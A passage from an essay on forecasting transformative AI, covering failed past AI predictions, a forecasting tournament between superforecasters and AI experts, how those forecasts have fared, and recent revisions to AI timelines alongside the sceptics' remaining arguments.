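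Historical records also come only from survivors. Imagine a hundred remote islands, each with an even chance in any century of an eruption that kills everyone on it. After three centuries, only about a dozen islands still have people, and none of their chronicles mentions such an eruption. In the same way, people could never look back on a catastrophe that had killed everyone. But this doesn't explain why nobody has ever ruled the world. A world empire would have left plenty of people to write about it, so its absence is evidence that competition has been hard to end.

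Sceptics can reasonably reply that people who wrongly predicted upheaval also thought their own case was an exception. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many such predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Both could have correctly said that nothing like such a machine had ever existed, but their dates were still wrong.

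The website lists forecasts that failed and forecasts that are still open, but none that came true, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. Some of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing. Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. But the sceptics' main point holds, because showing that AI is unlike past technologies removes a reason to expect slow change without giving a reason to expect fast change. A forecaster who expects fast change needs a mechanism that would cause it, preferably one that leads to predictions other people can check before the upheaval arrives.

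### Forecasters who couldn't persuade each other

If arguments about reference classes could settle the matter, careful people who discussed them long enough should find their views moving closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a tournament described in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and 80 experts in AI and other subjects.

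One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially put the probability at 5 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 per cent. The organisers shared each side's arguments with the other and paid participants for accurately predicting the other side's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand its best points. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' was still 25 per cent.

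The tournament had dozens of other questions, so its participants may not have spent long enough on this one. The institute therefore asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together for two months. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the project, and they had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

In the Asterisk essay, a writer who doubts that growth will explode attributes the disagreement to weak evidence. Economic models such as Jones and Tonetti's produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so they give people on either side little reason to change their minds.

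People who reason correctly from the same evidence can still end up far apart if their starting beliefs differ. Suppose both groups read a study that would be twice as likely to appear if explosive growth were coming as if it were not. Someone who began at 2.5 per cent should move to about 5, and someone who began at 25 should move to 40. The study would have to be 13 times as likely, rather than twice as likely, to bring the first person up to 25 per cent.

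### How the forecasts have fared

The growth question could stay open until 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent.

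Across all the questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, partly because both groups expected too much progress in green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The most accurate short-term forecasters also didn't share a particular view about long-term risks, so the results can't show which side is right about growth.

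Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend. This supports using base rates, but the choice of trend matters. People who compare AI with electricity expect slow change, but AI has improved very rapidly in recent years. AI's own record has been the better reference class, at least for predicting its abilities.

More recent forecasts have also mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to eighteen. Some other forecasts were also too optimistic. According to Epoch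 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, many people expected scores close to 90 per cent on one popular test of programming ability by the end of 2025, but the best models reached only about 80.

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed record of its own forecasts. The early predictions in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all the software engineers at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts hardly moved in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

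The forecasts changed much more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that other experts also said in November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

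The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November, and they have not worked out why it was wrong. Their new methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so another assessment could move the forecasts a long way again, in either direction.

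All these corrections concern what AI can do. They should change the mind of anyone who expected ordinary growth because they thought capable AI was a long way off. Someone who expected clinical trials, planning permission and slow-moving institutions to keep growth ordinary has much less reason to reconsider, since AI has improved about as fast as the optimists said and economic growth has stayed near its usual rate.

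### What a sceptic can still claim

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, makes a similar distinction. He argues that astonishing things seldom happen, so it is reasonable to start out doubting that the fastest transformation in human history will occur in the next few years. But he thinks sceptics should stop describing AI as fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that progress is about to hit a wall, or assuming that human abilities have some mysterious source that machines can't reproduce.

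Sceptics can still claim that AI will be slower to improve itself than enthusiasts expect, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually. Williams finds these arguments plausible but thinks none of them is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to accept that the enthusiasts may be right, and he wants governments and the public to give that possibility a good deal of weight in their decisions.

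His starting point is a more convincing reason to doubt predicted dates than to doubt where AI is heading. Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, but it happened nearly thirty years later than he forecast.

If sceptics are right about the speed of change, though, that would support much of their case about competition, because rivals could use the extra years to copy the leader. Accepting the direction of change also affects which past cases are relevant. If machines eventually far surpass people, steam engines and electricity become a poor guide to relations between people and machines, since neither technology could outthink the people who used it. They could remain a reasonable guide to relations between two firms or states whose AIs are about equally good. If having similar minds kept past rivals in balance, having similar AIs might do the same.
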